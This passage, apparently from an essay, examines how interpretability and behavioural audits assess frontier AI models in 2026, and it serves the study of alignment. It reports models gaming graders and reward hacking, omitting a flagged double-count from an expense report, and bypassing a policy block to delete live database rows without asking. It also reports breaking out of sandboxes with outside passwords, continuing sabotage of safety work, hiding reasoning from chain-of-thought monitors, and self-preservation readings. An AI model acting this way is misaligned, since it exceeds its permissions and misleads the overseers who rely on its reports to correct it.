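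Anthropic offered two explanations. The first is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than the ordinary tests suggested. The second is that the model may recognise misuse partly by assessing whether a request is a test. In that case, it would do the same with real users, and the suppression disabled something useful. Mowshowitz thought it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representation becomes active when real users attempt misuse.

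The suppression was also incomplete. According to Mowshowitz, steering made the model mention testing less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested, which could still have affected its behaviour.

As in other steering experiments, the rise is also hard to interpret without random directions as a control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model helps with 2% of harmful requests normally, 5% with evaluation awareness suppressed, and 4% when researchers shift its activations by the same amount in random directions. Only one of the three extra percentage points would then be related to the model recognising a test.

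### Reading the activations of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic inspected Claude Mythos Preview using a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on the system card, lists some of the features it found, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find which features mattered for a particular output, Anthropic estimated how much the output would change if each feature were slightly stronger or weaker.

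Anthropic also used such features to monitor training. During the later stages, an automated process sampled transcripts and checked for active features related to deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend (companion notes, *Section 4b*). Features for rule violation and concealment were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when there was no sign of this in its written reasoning (*Section 4a*). Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals.

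In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Interpretability work indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. According to figures from the same card cited by Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks that were especially easy to cheat on, and it exploited this in 6%. This mostly affected how the model presented its work rather than the code itself.

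An inspector can learn more from these readings than from the transcripts, but "aware" is a strong word for what they show about the model. A feature for rule violation might be active only because the prompt states a rule, much as a model can represent fear without having it. To connect the feature with the model's own conduct, researchers would have to change the feature's activity and see whether the model broke fewer rules.

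### Opus 5 and the grader nobody mentioned

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains how the company used a natural-language autoencoder to describe the model's activations at each token. An investigator based on Claude received transcripts with these descriptions and looked for places where the activations seemed to conflict with the written reasoning, or to contain more than the model had expressed. Claude then grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed the result.

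In one transcript, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and found a receipt that fell under two overlapping rules, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the autoencoder produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without noting the overlap.

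Someone who read only the text could have noticed that the promised note was missing. The activations provided a possible reason, that the model was guessing what a grader would overlook. Developers want this kind of information because a model that leaves out the note when it thinks nobody will check may leave out other things too. But Anthropic did not report altering the representation of the grader to see whether the note came back, so the reason remains a hypothesis.

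In another transcript, a model tried to delete rows from a company's live database, but a policy block stopped it. In its reasoning, it considered working around the block or handing the job back to the user, then used the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the readings included a claim that the user had already approved, but no approval appears in the transcript. If the reading is accurate, the model acted on a false belief about permission, which calls for a different remedy than knowingly ignoring instructions would.

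Anthropic was more cautious about a third theme. When the model wrote notes for its own future sessions, the phrase "self-preservation" often appeared in the readings. It was descriptive, like a label for a document, and did not express a wish to survive. Anthropic did not find this concerning in itself but thought it worth monitoring.

Two restrictions limit the conclusions this procedure can support. Anthropic ran it on transcripts that its behavioural monitors had already flagged, so it mostly explained suspicious conduct rather than looking for problems where the conduct seemed fine. The activations also came from an earlier training snapshot, not the released model. And because Anthropic gives no count for each theme and no comparison with unflagged transcripts, a reader can't tell whether thoughts about a grader are more common when the model cuts corners than when it works carefully.

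### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented another way to read activations. They started from a theory about the brain. People can report and reason with only a small part of what their brains are doing. Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of a person who can describe a plan about where to go shopping but doesn't notice the circuits that adjust posture. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have a similar division.

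Their tool is the *Jacobian lens*. As Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains, it identifies the concepts that activations are "poised to verbalize" by measuring their average effect on later outputs across many contexts. A simplified version shows the idea. Let h be a list of activations and z the score that the model later gives to some word. In each context, researchers calculate how much z would change if each number in h went up slightly, and then average over contexts:

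J = average of ∂z/∂h

reading = J · h

Suppose h is (4, 2). If raising the first number by one adds 0.5 to the score for "grader" on average, and raising the second by one adds 0.1, the reading for "grader" is 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.2. If the corresponding averages for "lunch" are −0.1 and 0.2, the reading for "lunch" is 0. The lens would show that the model is ready to output "grader", even if it never does. Unlike the logit lens, this lens accounts for how the later layers would change the activations.

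The lens describes an activation by its disposition, meaning what it would lead the model to say. This makes the reading easy to understand but limits what it can show. Because the lens averages across contexts, an effect that is strong in one context and reversed in another cancels out. According to Gurnee and colleagues, only a privileged minority of representations are available for report, while most processing is automatic and stays out of reach.

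If the travel assistant considers the airline's commission before leaving out the £90 flight, "commission" might show up in the lens's readings. But if training has given it a habit of leaving out cheaper flights, there may be no such thought to read. The lens is therefore better suited to catching deliberate deception than to establishing that a model is honest.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, examined the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They discussed the paper with Jack Lindsey, one of its authors, in May and June 2026, and it changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can try the method. It concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

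### Gram and the Astra models

Google DeepMind's *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) is an automated audit based on models' behaviour. It put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs, such as coding and research, that gave them an incentive to sabotage the work. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call overeagerness, in which a model played a role or pursued its goal too zealously.

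An investigating agent then ran experiments to find out what caused the misbehaviour. Making the scenarios more realistic and removing nudges towards sabotage tended to bring the rate close to zero. If the model behaved well only because it recognised a test, more convincing scenarios should have produced more sabotage. The drop suggests instead that the original scenarios overstated the problem. However, a scenario that seems realistic to researchers may still contain signs of a test that a model can detect.

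Lindner and colleagues altered the scenario, while Anthropic altered the model's internal response to it. Altering the scenario avoids the risk of damaging the model and shows directly which circumstances matter. But researchers can't remove a sign of testing that they haven't noticed. Suppressing the model's internal response might remove the effect of such a sign, if researchers had found the right representation.

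OpenAI's published evidence for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also comes from outside the activations. It depends heavily on the *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes before its answer. This text can reveal plans that the answer doesn't mention, but a model may leave things out of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

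OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected. They found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

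The two results need to be read together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 of those cases, while Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught 40. Astra would have half the flags but only a fifth less misbehaviour. OpenAI's other evaluations also found Astra better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability mostly or entirely to causes other than a new technique called recurrent depth. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on LessWrong, doubts this. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing alignment "beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

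Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A developer doesn't need to understand a model's internals to make that decision, because repeated test failures are good evidence of a disposition to fail in similar conditions, whatever structure is responsible. Internal inspection is more useful when a model passes its tests.

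### What outsiders have been able to check

Anthropic gave a pre-release version of Opus 5 to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety work when used as a research agent. In one experiment, AISI started the agent partway through an act of sabotage and recorded whether it continued. The table gives the results that Anthropic reproduced in the card, alongside those for earlier Claude models. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models saw pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an artificial copy, and had to pick the real one.

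| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed | Picked the real transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% | 84% |
| Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 95% |

Opus 5 continued the sabotage in two of 1,482 attempts. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, its true rate in such tests is probably below about 0.4%. But Opus 5 was also the best at telling real transcripts from copies, and Santos-Grueiro's bound on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use is too loose to be reassuring here. Judging a single conversation is harder than comparing two, but even if a model judged single conversations correctly only 88% of the time, the bound would allow a difference of about 80 percentage points.

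Mythos 5 was second best at recognizing real transcripts but behaved by far the worst, so the table doesn't show that better recognition leads to better behavior. AISI's new methods for making tests realistic seem to have partly worked, because Opus 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of the ordinary runs. But AISI warned that models may be able to act on such a suspicion without mentioning it, and said there is some evidence that they can.

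Reading activations could help to settle that question, but AISI describes having access to the model's answers and full chain of thought. AISI's methods also came partly from joint research with Anthropic. METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of the newest Claude model, Mythos 5.2. The findings that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* are about whether the model could automate AI research, so they provide little evidence about its values.

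Outsiders can repeat an interpretability method on an open model, and some can put questions to a closed model before release. But the published accounts do not describe anyone outside Anthropic checking the company's interpretations of Claude against Claude's activations.

### How much the conclusions rest on internal readings

The executive summary of the Opus 5 card describes the model as Anthropic's most aligned so far on the automated behavioural audit and reports what monitoring of internal use had caught. It omits the autoencoder readings, which appear later, in a part of the card about how far the assessment can be trusted. In July, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk as "low".

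Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the argument behind the rating. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that shows in most situations and has gone unnoticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the particular training processes used for these models, and the alignment assessment. Internal readings could contribute directly only to the alignment assessment, alongside thousands of behavioural tests. The report discusses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

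Some of the most concrete findings came from reading training episodes rather than from tests or activations. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff read some episodes and noticed that a few tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, then rewarded it for guessing one, such as "admin123". Anthropic's *System Card* for the model reports that around half of the computer-use tasks either rewarded such cheating or left room for it, and that every current Claude model tried to get past a login screen in every trial of a new test. The training history led Anthropic to the disposition's stimulus (a login screen) and its manifestation (trying to get past it), but no one identified its categorical basis in the weights.

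One reason to rely more on interpretability is that the alternatives are getting weaker. Models recognise tests more easily, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, also objects that monitoring the chain of thought misses reasoning that isn't written down. Activation readings don't depend on what the model writes, and in the expense audit they suggested a motive that appeared nowhere in the text.

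Another objection in the same critique is that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This also applies to interpretability. For Opus 5, Claude read the autoencoder's descriptions and sorted them into themes, and for Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 was both an investigator and the judge in the behavioural audit. If Claude models share a blind spot, adding more of them won't reveal it, although human reviewers might.

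Researchers who build and test these tools have published doubts about them. Karvonen and colleagues' natural-language autoencoder rarely identified causes, Ladner and Althoff's sparse autoencoder was sensitive to synonyms, and tools that read activations never beat the best questioning on AuditBench. None of these studies used Claude's activations, and the tools may do better on a larger model with better-trained autoencoders. But the results mean that a reading such as "the grader likely won't care" should count as a lead to follow up, like the clues from weight differences.

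Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), makes the follow-up more pressing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also mentioned the possibility of being under evaluation more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 21% to 3.1% could be due to better training or to better recognition of tests. Rerunning the tasks with the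 suspicion suppressed, while controlling for the damage that suppression does, would help distinguish these explanations.
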